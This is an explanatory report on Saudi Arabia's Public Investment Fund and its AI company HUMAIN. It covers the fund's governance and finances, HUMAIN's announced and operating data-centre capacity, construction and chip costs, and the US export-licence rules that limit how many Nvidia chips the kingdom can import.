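# Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the build-up of AI computing power in the Gulf

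## What is the Public Investment Fund, and how did it turn to AI?

The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. Its chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler. At the end of 2025 it held a little over $900 billion and had more than 220 companies in its portfolio, making it the seventh-largest fund of its kind, according to Tim Callen of the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think-tank (*Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction*, October 2026). Its holdings range from Saudi banks to an English football club. In May 2025 the PIF founded HUMAIN, a company meant to build AI data centres and AI models in Saudi Arabia. By then the fund had been investing in technology for almost ten years, mostly abroad and with mixed results.

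AI companies use the word "compute" for the processing power that trains and runs their models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together. Electricity and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can hold, so the industry measures its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) of power. One megawatt runs several hundred of the newest GPUs. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) cites official figures showing that Saudi data centres of every kind had 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology investor, cites an estimate by the property firm JLL that the world total was about 100 GW in 2025, which would give the kingdom roughly half a percent. "Frontier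 AI" means the most capable models at a given time, and the few companies that build them.

### Who decides, and where the money comes from

A royal decree created PIF in 1971, and for more than forty years the fund answered to the Ministry of Finance. It gained real independence in two steps. In 2014 it received the power to found companies at home and abroad without the approval of the Council of Ministers, according to Saudipedia's *Public Investment Fund (PIF)*. In 2015 the Council of Ministers moved it, under what Argaam lists as Resolution 270, to the new Council of Economic and Development Affairs, which Mohammed bin Salman chairs.

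He chairs the fund because, under PIF's *Public Investment Fund Law*, whoever presides over the council also chairs the fund's board. The board sets the investment strategy and target returns, and it approves borrowing and the annual budget. It must submit its main policies and a detailed annual report to the council, which can order changes to the policies. This gives the council a formal check on the board, but the same man heads both, so it is hard to see how the check constrains him. The board also appoints the outside auditor and decides how much of the annual report to make public. Human-rights groups criticise the fund partly for this concentration of power.

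Yasir Al-Rumayyan has been the fund's governor since September 2015. He holds the rank of minister, carries out the board's decisions and represents the fund. He is also chairman of Aramco, the state oil company. When Aramco bought 49% of HUMAIN in November 2026, he therefore chaired the buyer and ran the fund that had founded HUMAIN. The law forbids board members to vote on matters in which they have a personal interest. It is at least doubtful that a second state post counts as a personal interest, since both companies have the same owner.

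The fund's money comes from returns on what it owns, from the state (in cash or in assets) and from borrowing. PIF (2026) puts its assets at $150 billion in 2015 and around $530 billion in 2021. Most of the later growth, as AGSI shows, came from the government's transfer of 16% of Aramco's shares, worth about $320 billion, rather than from investment returns. The transfer raised the fund's total immediately, but the shares can help pay for a data centre only if the fund sells them, borrows against them or saves up the dividends. The $900 billion figure is therefore a poor guide to what PIF can spend on AI.

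### The SoftBank Vision Fund

PIF's first large technology purchase was a $3.5 billion stake in the ride-hailing company Uber in 2016. It next said it would put up to $45 billion over five years into the Vision Fund, a $100 billion technology fund that SoftBank was raising and to which SoftBank itself would contribute $28 billion (Fortune, 2017). The Vision Fund's declared interests included artificial intelligence and robotics, along with computational biology, financial technology and many other fields.

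PIF provided nearly half the money but got rather little control, as SoftBank chose the investments. According to Axios' *SoftBank raises $93 billion for its massive tech fund* (2017), PIF could stay out of deals above a certain size and sit in on the meetings where SoftBank discussed them, but it had no vote.

Outside investors put money into the fund under two sets of terms. Ordinary equity earns a share of the fund's profit. Preferred equity earns a fixed 7% a year on the capital contributed, paid every June and December, and ranks ahead of ordinary equity when the fund returns money. SoftBank Group's financial report for the year to March 2026 sets out these terms but combines the outside investors in a single line, so it doesn't show PIF's own split. Axios' *The complicated future of SoftBank Vision Fund* (2019) describes a 60/40 split "between traditional and preferred". That wording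 implies that preferred equity was the 40%, but the article's figures only work if it was the 60%, because the article ties the 7% payment to more than $40 billion of about $75 billion in outside money.

On that reading, PIF's commitment breaks down as follows:

- preferred equity: 60% of $45 billion, or $27 billion
- ordinary equity: 40% of $45 billion, or $18 billion
- fixed payment: 7% of $27 billion, or about $1.9 billion a year

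If the proportions were reversed, the payment would be $1.26 billion. Either figure is a maximum, because the 7% applied only to money that SoftBank had already called in. By June 2019 all the outside investors together had received $1.6 billion, and Axios noted that some of it came from their own contributions. The payment was also less safe than a bond's. *Softbank Vision Fund highlights how investors should analyse structures*, a column in The National, points out that nobody guaranteed either the 7% or the capital behind it, so the preferred units would be worthless if the fund lost everything.

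SoftBank's Vision Fund began with the right to take over some of SoftBank's existing holdings, including its shares in Nvidia and just under a quarter of the British chip designer Arm (SoftBank Group, 2017). It later bought into ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the office-rental company WeWork, whose later bankruptcy wiped out the fund's original shares. By 30 June 2026, the fund had spent $87.8 billion on investments and made $29.1 billion on them before fees and taxes. According to SoftBank Group, its investors as a group had received, or still held, $1.28 for every dollar they had paid in. If each dollar had stayed in for the full nine years, that would be a return of less than 3% a year. The true rate is higher because SoftBank called the money in stages and has already returned a good deal of it, but it is still less than people hope for from a venture fund that started in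 2017 with a stake in Nvidia.

The Vision Fund sold its entire Nvidia stake in January 2019 for about $3.6 billion, almost four years before the release of ChatGPT led to a shortage of Nvidia's chips. Through the fund, PIF had held an indirect share in Nvidia, whose products HUMAIN now needs American permission to buy. PIF also missed out on SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on which SoftBank plans to spend $65 billion in total. That stake belongs to a second Vision Fund, into which no outside investor had paid cash by March 2026. Of the first fund's big holdings, ByteDance has the clearest claim to be an AI company.

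The fixed payments have mostly ended. Only $3.7 billion of preferred equity remained in March 2026 across all outside investors.

### Plans for an AI industry at home

The Vision Fund gave PIF shares in foreign technology companies but built nothing in Saudi Arabia. The investment vehicles that came next were meant to build there. Much of the press coverage of them concerned plans, and the sums in the headlines are far larger than any publicly known spending that followed.

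PIF made a modest first attempt at AI through the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, which it owned. In 2022 the company agreed to put 776 million riyals (about $207 million) into a joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. SenseTime was already on a US trade blacklist, and few Saudi AI projects would choose such a partner now.

Mohammed bin Salman launched Alat, a much more ambitious project, in February 2024. It was a PIF company that would manufacture electronics and industrial goods in the kingdom, including semiconductors and robots, and Bloomberg reported that it planned to invest $100 billion by 2030. One of its completed investments was $2 billion, or 2% of that amount, in convertible bonds of the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. The deal closed in January 2025 and included a promise to build a factory in Saudi Arabia.

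In March 2024 The New York Times reported that PIF was discussing an AI fund of about $40 billion and had talked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about a partnership. In November Bloomberg reported another scheme, "Project Transcendence", with backing of up to $100 billion for data centres, start-ups and recruitment. Both reports described intentions and relied on unnamed people who knew of the discussions. The three headline figures probably overlap, and some of the money may never have been budgeted, so their sum of $240 billion, more than a quarter of the fund's assets, is not a reliable total. HUMAIN launched in May 2025, six months after the Bloomberg report.

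PIF bet on the use of AI as well as its supply. In September 2025, the fund and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Affinity Partners, agreed to buy the video-game company Electronic Arts for $55 billion, borrowing about $20 billion of the price. The Financial Times reported that the buyers were counting on AI to cut the company's costs, which would make the debt easier to service.

### The fund's finances in 2026

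HUMAIN has arrived at a time of poor returns for the fund that founded it. The fund's total shareholder return in 2025 was minus 4.2%, according to The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF’s profit doubles on higher revenue* (2026), although its revenue rose 9% to $120 billion and its net profit more than doubled to $17 billion. Callen's estimate of the 2025 return is similar, and he puts the loss for 2024 at 2.2%. Global stock markets rose by more than 40% over those two years, according to The Economist's *Saudi Arabia’s $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026).

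The profit and the loss are compatible because net profit includes the earnings of companies that PIF controls, including several banks, while the return also includes changes in the market value of the shares it owns, and the Saudi stock market did badly in 2025. The fund also fell short of its own target of $1.09 trillion in assets, with $910 billion at the end of 2025 on a preliminary count, as Saba and Ramadan reported for Reuters. The shortfall is about a sixth of the target, which seems too large to call slight, as Middle East Online's *Saudi PIF assets reach $910 billion in 2025, below Vision 2030 target* (2026) does.

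Cash is the more pressing matter for AI. AGSI finds that the large transfers from the government have dried up and that PIF increasingly pays for new investments with debt. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Public Investment Fund Doubles Profit to SAR65 Billion, Pivots to Debt* reports that the state's cash injections fell by more than 90% in 2025 and that borrowing rose by nearly a third. It is a minor outlet, but the direction agrees with Callen's account. In May 2026 the fund's financing arm issued $2.5 billion of notes at 6.25%, due in 2056, according to GACI First Investment Company's *Publication of Pricing Supplement* (2026). The interest is about $156 million a year for thirty years. A data centre built with this money has to earn more than 6.25% a year before PIF is any better off, and its GPUs will be obsolete long before the debt is due.

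The fund's strategy for 2026–2030 is partly a response to this. According to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund* (2026), after a decade of rapid growth, new companies and large injections of capital, PIF now wants higher returns, more efficient investment and more private money alongside its own. It is less clear which projects will lose out, and Callen complains that the published documents leave this open, but there are some signs. LIV Golf, the fund's rival to the main American golf tour, filed for bankruptcy in September 2026, and the press has reported a restructuring at Neom, the planned desert megacity. PIF also recorded nearly $30 billion in impairments, or write-downs on assets that have lost value, over 2024 and 2025. The new discipline has exceptions, since PIF has kept propping up Lucid, an American maker of electric cars.

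The fund has also cut back on American shares. During 2025 its US-listed holdings fell from 62 companies to five, and their value from $27 billion to $13 billion, though it may have moved some of the shares to other companies in its group. Al-Rumayyan says investment abroad will continue, according to Zawya's *PIF chief*. The war with Iran and Houthi attacks on the kingdom make that forecast less certain.

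The companies PIF owns are under pressure to find money elsewhere. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the fund had been explicit that "portfolio companies must reduce their draw on the sovereign". The wording is Davis's rather than the fund's, but it fits PIF's strategy and the state of its accounts. State capital had paid for most of HUMAIN's growth, but by September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and looking for outside investors to help pay for its next data centres.

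## What is HUMAIN building, and how much of it is running?

HUMAIN has announced far more computing power than it runs. Of its systems running in August 2026, the only one with a published size probably had a capacity of 1.1 MW. The company aims to have 3 GW by 2030, well over 2,000 times as much. Part of the difference is under construction, and much of the rest depends on preliminary agreements.

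### The company, its products and its owners

PIF launched HUMAIN during talks between President Trump and the Saudi leadership, to bring the kingdom's various AI projects into one company. Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, used to run the Japanese mobile network Rakuten Mobile and then Aramco Digital, according to Converge Digest. HUMAIN has four lines of business: data centres, the computing equipment and cloud services inside them, AI models, and applications for companies and governments. (A cloud service rents out computing power over a network, so its customers need not own chips.)

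HUMAIN's best-known model is ALLaM, a large language model built for Arabic. In a press release reprinted in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), PIF and Aramco call it one of the world's most powerful Arabic models of its kind, but they give no test results. Judging the claim would require comparing ALLaM's scores with those of the leading American and Chinese models on the same Arabic questions, preferably in an independent test. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that HUMAIN also offers a chatbot called HUMAIN Chat, HUMAIN One for businesses, and a line of computers called Horizon. HUMAIN (2025) planned to train the chatbot with Nemotron, open AI technology from the American company Nvidia.

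Aramco agreed in October 2025 to take a stake in HUMAIN and closed the deal on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). PIF keeps 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The cash goes to HUMAIN rather than PIF, so PIF owns a smaller share of a company that has more money. HUMAIN's value can't be calculated from the deal because nobody has published a value for the other assets. The cash alone would imply about $5.3 billion.

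### Targets and projects

Hancock reports that in September 2026 HUMAIN was aiming for 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. In November PIF and Aramco announced 3 GW of "AI data centre capacity" by 2030, but did not explain why this figure was higher.

The 1.9 GW and 3 GW targets may differ partly because they count different things. A data centre uses electricity for computing, which the industry calls the IT load, and for cooling. The National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender that finances HUMAIN, asks borrowers to aim for total power of at most 1.4 times the IT load, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). If the older 1.9 GW target was IT load and the 3 GW target is total power, the older target would be about 2.7 GW of total power at that ratio. The remaining 0.3 GW could be Aramco's computing assets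 or an increase in ambition. Either target is several times the 467 MW that all Saudi data centres had in early 2026.

The table sorts the main projects by how far along they were in late November 2026. Some rows overlap, because Nvidia's chips need data centres to house them and the Nebius capacity is part of Oxagon, so adding up the sizes would count some megawatts twice.

| Status | Project and partner | Size | Date |
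|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | HUMAIN's cloud, on Nvidia chips | probably 1.1 MW | August 2026 |
| Operating | AMD and Cisco systems | not published | August 2026 |
| Under construction | First data centre by the contractor MIS | 50 MW | work continuing in August 2026 |
| Under construction | Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | due from late 2027 or in 2028 |
| Contracted | Further data centres by MIS | 200 MW | contract expanded August 2026 |
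| Out to tender | Al-Saad data centre, Riyadh | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | October 2026 |
| Planned, partly subject to final agreements | New Nvidia chips | 84 MW | late 2026 to August 2027 |
| Preliminary agreement | Nebius, as a customer at Oxagon | up to 50 MW | October 2026 |
| Announced | AMD and Cisco expansion | up to 250 MW, then up to 1 GW | from 2027; by 2030 |
| Announced | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | up to 50 MW | by 2028 |
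| Announced | Together AI | 250 MW | August 2026 |
| Announced | xAI | 500 MW | November 2025 |
| Announced | Qualcomm chips | 200 MW | 2025, to start in 2026 |
| Announced | AirTrunk | about $3 billion at first | October 2025 |
| Announced | Groq chips | not given | 2025 |

### What is running

HUMAIN opened its cloud service around the time of LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh that began at the end of August 2026. The service runs on Nvidia's B300 chips, and the Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, according to Middle East AI News. Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 was about more than AI. Here's what unfolded* describes a locally hosted AI platform that is currently 1.1 MW and should reach 35.1 MW by 2027. This platform is very probably HUMAIN's cloud, because the company's October plan adds 14 MW of B300 chips and another 20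 MW for the cloud, which would bring 1.1 MW to exactly 35.1 MW.

HUMAIN's next batch of B300 chips needs about 2.3 kW per GPU, so 1.1 MW would run around 470 of them. Customers were using more than 90% of the cluster. This is weak evidence of demand on the scale HUMAIN is planning for, though Middle East AI News takes it as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. A few government departments could use all 470 GPUs, while HUMAIN will eventually need customers for hundreds of thousands.

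The second working system uses GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and networking equipment from Cisco. It is serving customers inside and outside Saudi Arabia, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The companies have not published its size, so 1.1 MW is a lower limit on what HUMAIN runs.

Saudi Compute, an anonymous website, gives a much bigger figure. It lists two HUMAIN data centres of 100 MW each, in Riyadh and Dammam, as having opened in 2026, though the entry's heading says the first quarter and its text says the second. The buildings could be standing with few chips inside, but it seems unwise to count them without confirmation from a named source.

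HUMAIN also rents space in other companies' buildings. Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology contractor, won an order worth about 51 million riyals ($14 million) in October 2025 to house a HUMAIN cluster, according to Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025).

### The buildings

MIS is also HUMAIN's main builder. In August 2026, HUMAIN expanded one of its contracts with MIS from 50 MW to 250 MW, at a price of more than $2.34 billion, about seven times MIS's 2025 revenue. The order gave the two brothers who control MIS a combined paper fortune of about $1.4 billion, according to *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026). Work on the additional 200 MW had not begun in August, while the original 50 MW was keeping to its earlier schedule, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project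 to 250MW With MIS Deal*.

The price comes to about $9.4 million per megawatt. HUMAIN is tendering another data centre in Riyadh at a similar estimated cost, $1 billion for 100 MW, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that HUMAIN has also picked a contractor for the shared infrastructure of a 6 GW campus. The contractor joins while the design is still in progress, an arrangement called early contractor involvement, so the award is well short of a commitment to build 6 GW.

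HUMAIN and the data-centre developer DataVolt are building a campus at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city on the Red Sea coast. Reports give the campus's size as 100 MW, 360 MW or 1.5 GW because the figures cover different parts of one plan. According to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), the partners have started on 100 MW of a 360 MW phase, and the whole campus is supposed to reach 1.5 GW.

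In February 2025, Neom and DataVolt described the full 1.5 GW as a first phase that would be operating by 2028, with an investment of about $5 billion. MEED now expects only the first 100 MW in 2028, one-fifteenth of the capacity promised for that year. The original budget was also never very plausible as a full cost. It allowed $3.3 million per megawatt, roughly a third of what HUMAIN is paying MIS, before the cost of chips.

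### Chips and customers

HUMAIN's latest, more definite plan for Nvidia chips is much smaller than the totals announced earlier. Nvidia first described up to 500 MW of capacity over five years, beginning with 18,000 of its GB300 chips. In November 2025 HUMAIN raised this to as many as 600,000 GPUs within three years, some of them in the United States. The October 2026 plan covers about 27,000 GPUs.

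According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), about 6,000 B300 GPUs (14 MW) should start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, and about 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs (70 MW) in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would get 50 MW of the Vera Rubin capacity, and HUMAIN's cloud would get the other 20 MW. The Vera Rubin part is still subject to final agreements, and HUMAIN has not made clear whether the combined 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets. All of these chips need American export licences, so HUMAIN does not fully control the timetable.

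The plan does allow a useful conversion from power to chips:

- 84 MW divided by 27,000 GPUs is about 3.1 kW per GPU
- 3 GW divided by 3.1 kW is roughly 960,000 GPUs
- 600,000 GPUs at 3.1 kW each need almost 1.9 GW

The 3.1 kW figure includes each GPU's share of the surrounding equipment. It will change with the chips used, since the B300 batch needs 2.3 kW per GPU and the Vera Rubin batch needs 3.3 kW.

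The same conversion makes the AWS deal look smaller. In November 2025 Amazon (2025) announced plans for up to 150,000 AI chips in a Saudi "AI Zone". At 3.1 kW each, these would need about 470 MW, as much as all the kingdom's data centres combined had a few months later. By LEAP, HUMAIN and AWS were planning up to 50 MW by 2028, according to MENA Startup Digest's *LEAP 2026 Brings Around $15B In AI and Tech Deals*. That is enough for about 16,000 chips. Amazon's own Trainium chips may need less power than Nvidia's, and the 50 MW may be only a first stage. Even so, the two plans are hard to reconcile unless the deal has shrunk or much of it is now due after 2028.

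AMD's plans have grown since 2025, when it agreed with HUMAIN on 500 MW over five years for $10 billion. Their venture with Cisco now aims for up to 250 MW from 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. Fortune (2025) also lists HUMAIN's agreement with Qualcomm, an American chip designer, and its partnership with Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running AI models. AirTrunk, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, would help HUMAIN develop, finance and operate data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

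The 500 MW project with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the largest single data centre HUMAIN has announced with a customer, but its status is unclear. Arab News and Hancock still named xAI among HUMAIN's partners in September 2026. In November, Nexithon Technologies reviewed HUMAIN's building work and covered MIS, Oxagon, AirTrunk and the AMD venture, but not xAI. It is safest to treat the project as an announcement until someone reports a site and a building contract.

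A lender will care most about off-take agreements, in which a customer commits to buy a stated amount of a data centre's capacity. HUMAIN's closest equivalent at Oxagon is a preliminary agreement with Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, for up to 50 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) puts the start of operations at the end of 2027, somewhat earlier than MEED does. Infra wants at least half of a project's capacity under contract or in advanced negotiation before it completes a loan. The Nebius agreement could cover up to half of Oxagon's first 100 MW, so its size may be deliberate.

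HUMAIN could use some of the remaining capacity itself to train and run ALLaM, but that would bring in outside money only if people paid for the products.

### What 3 GW would cost

HUMAIN signed two loan agreements with Infra on 8 November 2026, worth up to $667 million in total. One provides up to $293.3 million to buy and install GPUs with an IT load of about 25 MW, according to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026). That is $11.7 million per megawatt, or about $36,000 per GPU, assuming each GPU uses 3.1 kW. At the same rate, the chips for 3 GW would cost $35 billion. Buildings at the MIS price would add $28 billion, for a total of about $63 billion.

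This rough estimate could easily be too low, because a lender seldom pays the whole price of what it finances. The AMD deal provides a second estimate: $10 billion for 500 MW is $20 million per megawatt, or $60 billion for 3 GW. If AMD's figure includes the buildings, the two estimates agree well. If it covers only the chips, Infra is lending less than 60% of their cost and the total for 3 GW is nearer $90 billion. If the 3 GW includes power for cooling, HUMAIN would need fewer chips and the total cost would be lower.

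Toward this cost, HUMAIN has Aramco's $2.6 billion and the Infra loans, and it hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors. These would total $5.8 billion, about 9% of the lower estimate. Partners would pay for some of the rest, and PIF may add more. But the Saudi state controls both Aramco and Infra, so their money reduces how much PIF has to provide without bringing in much private capital.

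A share listing could do that. Amin has aimed to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029, but it has set no firm date or size. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal pointed out to Hancock that a 2029 listing would come before most of the spending.

Private investors will also want to see revenue. Together AI, a San Francisco cloud company, plans a 250 MW data centre with HUMAIN that would reach $5 billion in annualised gross revenue in its first year, according to Middle East AI News. That is $20 million per megawatt, so a year's sales at that rate would nearly cover the lower estimate of the cost of the chips and the building. Few businesses come close to this, and the target is probably a sales pitch.

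### Power and war

The second Infra loan, of up to $373.3 million, pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW of future IT load. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will replace chips as the constraint on projects. Cost is another possible explanation. The connections cost about $0.4 million per megawatt, roughly 3% of the GPU loan's amount per megawatt, so building them early is cheap compared with leaving chips waiting for power.

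Saudi Arabia advertises itself to AI companies as a place with cheap, available electricity. HUMAIN has not published what it pays for power. At Infra's ratio of 1.4, a megawatt of chips uses about 12.3 million kilowatt-hours a year, so electricity three cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than a competitor's would save about $370,000. If the chips last five years, they cost $2.3 million a year per megawatt, which makes the saving about 16% of the chip bill. A two-month delay in switching the chips on would cancel a year of that saving. The stronger argument for the kingdom is that it might connect large sites quickly, but HUMAIN has yet to show this at the scale it plans.

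The war between the United States and Iran has made delays and attacks on data centres more likely. In early March 2026, drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS moved its customers' work to other regions and warned that recovery would be "prolonged". Hancock describes the attacks as the first to directly target and disrupt a large American technology company's data centres.

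None of the three sites was in Saudi Arabia, and HUMAIN says its schedule has not changed. El Chmouri and Sazonov report that construction has continued across the Gulf. It is less certain that customers will sign long contracts for buildings within range of drones. Together AI and Nebius came forward months after the strikes, which is mildly encouraging for HUMAIN, although Nebius has not made a final commitment.

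## What decides how many American AI chips Saudi Arabia can get?

Saudi Arabia can have as many advanced American AI chips as the US government will license. The only HUMAIN licence whose size is public dates from November 2025 and covers the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is enough for less than 4% of the 3 GW that HUMAIN wants by 2030. The rest depends on future decisions by the US Commerce Department, which has published few of its criteria. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates (UAE) got better terms in July 2026, and its main AI company can now import the same chips without a licence.

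### Why the kingdom needs a licence

An export licence is US government permission to send controlled goods to a foreign buyer. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, and names the goods, the recipient and the end users. The Bureau can approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. American rules still apply after the chips arrive, so HUMAIN may also need permission to send them to another country or hand them to another company inside Saudi Arabia.

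Whether a sale needs a licence depends largely on the buyer's country group, a Commerce Department list of countries that share the same export rules. The Bureau requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). D:1 covers national-security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country in one of these groups is exempt if it also belongs to A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners.

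Saudi Arabia needs licences for AI chips because it is in D:4, a list that Washington drew up to control missile technology, and in neither of the favoured groups. Kuwait and Qatar are in the same position. Saudi Arabia is also in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and has been in both D:3 and D:4 since at least 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011).

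### The rules from 2023 to 2026

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. In a rule that took effect in November 2023, the Bureau extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states, partly to stop Chinese companies from obtaining the chips through third countries. The rule also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that these companies' foreign subsidiaries still need a licence, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Chinese company's Saudi subsidiary would therefore need a licence even if Saudi Arabia became exempt.

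In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and limited how much computing power most countries could import. The rule made an exception for 18 allies, as the law firm King & Spalding explained, but Saudi Arabia was not among them.

The limits used total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. If the chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest result counts. According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000.

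The Diffusion Rule set the ordinary allocation for a country like Saudi Arabia at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 13,000 GB300s. HUMAIN's later licence allows well over twice that. But a company that passed the Bureau of Industry and Security's checks would have received its own allocation, which the Bureau told exporters would not count against the country's. American cloud companies with the highest level of approval could have put just under 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the exempt group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The law firm estimated that this could amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. So the rule might have allowed a large Saudi build-up, but owning the chips would have been easier for an American company than for HUMAIN.

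None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump was in Riyadh that day, where he announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026. The planned cap disappeared, but the 2023 licence requirement stayed, so Saudi Arabia gained less than the timing of the announcement might suggest.

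### The November 2025 licence

The first large approval came during Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised HUMAIN and G42, the main AI company in the UAE, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department said it would monitor. It did not publish the requirements, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think-tank that supports the sales, has asked the department to publish them because chipmakers and data-centre operators can't plan around rules they haven't seen.

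At the 3.1 kW per GPU in HUMAIN's latest plan, 35,000 chips need about 109 MW, or 3.6% of its 3 GW target. HUMAIN would therefore need about 27 licences of this size to reach the target. The Middle East Institute's rule of thumb of 500,000 chips per gigawatt gives a lower estimate of 70 MW for the same number of chips.

The licence may not even cover HUMAIN's current order. The roughly 27,000 GPUs due by August 2027 look like comfortably fewer than 35,000. But the licence counts in GB300 equivalents, and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes these as a measure of computing power. Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin GPU at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training, and higher for running finished models. If the Commerce Department compares chips by TPP, the order works out as follows:

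- 6,000 B300s: a little under 6,000 GB300 equivalents
- 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs: at least 49,000 GB300 equivalents
- total: about 55,000, against a limit of 35,000

About 15,000 of the Vera Rubin chips are for HUMAIN's unnamed American customer. If that customer gets its own licence, the rest come to roughly 20,000 equivalents, which fits within HUMAIN's existing licence. Otherwise HUMAIN probably needs a second licence before mid-2027, which could be one reason the Vera Rubin part of the order is still subject to final agreements.

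The two governments signed a Strategic AI Partnership during the same visit. It covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure, applications, training and investment, according to the *Joint Statement* (2025) by Saudi foreign minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan and US secretary of state Marco Rubio. The statement gives no number of chips or timetable and announces no change to the licence rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the November visit adds that the kingdom gets access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", but does not say how.

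Saudi Arabia also raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. That is more than PIF's total assets at the end of 2025, so the figure seems unlikely to be a spending plan. It may still have helped to secure the licence.

### What the UAE has that Saudi Arabia lacks

G42 and HUMAIN received identical approvals in November 2025. Eight months later the Bureau moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of mostly NATO members and other close allies. The UAE is the only A:5 member outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls on sensitive goods, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

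Under the change, chips can go without a licence only to UAE government agencies, to G42 and its affiliate Core42, and to eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE must still get a licence or apply to join the list. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the final recipient and every end user must be on the list. An approved company therefore can't buy chips on behalf of one that isn't.

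The Federal Register notice justifies the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help in Operation Epic Fury (the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026), its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. It also praises the UAE's own export controls and mentions that the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export-control officer in the country. The Bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE has promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

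Saudi Arabia can counter some of these points with the defence agreement it signed with the United States in November 2025, along with the AI partnership and the investment pledge. Its absence from the multilateral regimes can't be decisive, since the UAE is outside them too. The clearest differences are Washington's public confidence in Emirati export controls, the credit it gave the UAE for helping in the war, and the promise of matching investment in AI specifically. The Commerce Department has not explained why it left Saudi Arabia's status unchanged, so this explanation is inferred from its reasons for promoting the UAE.

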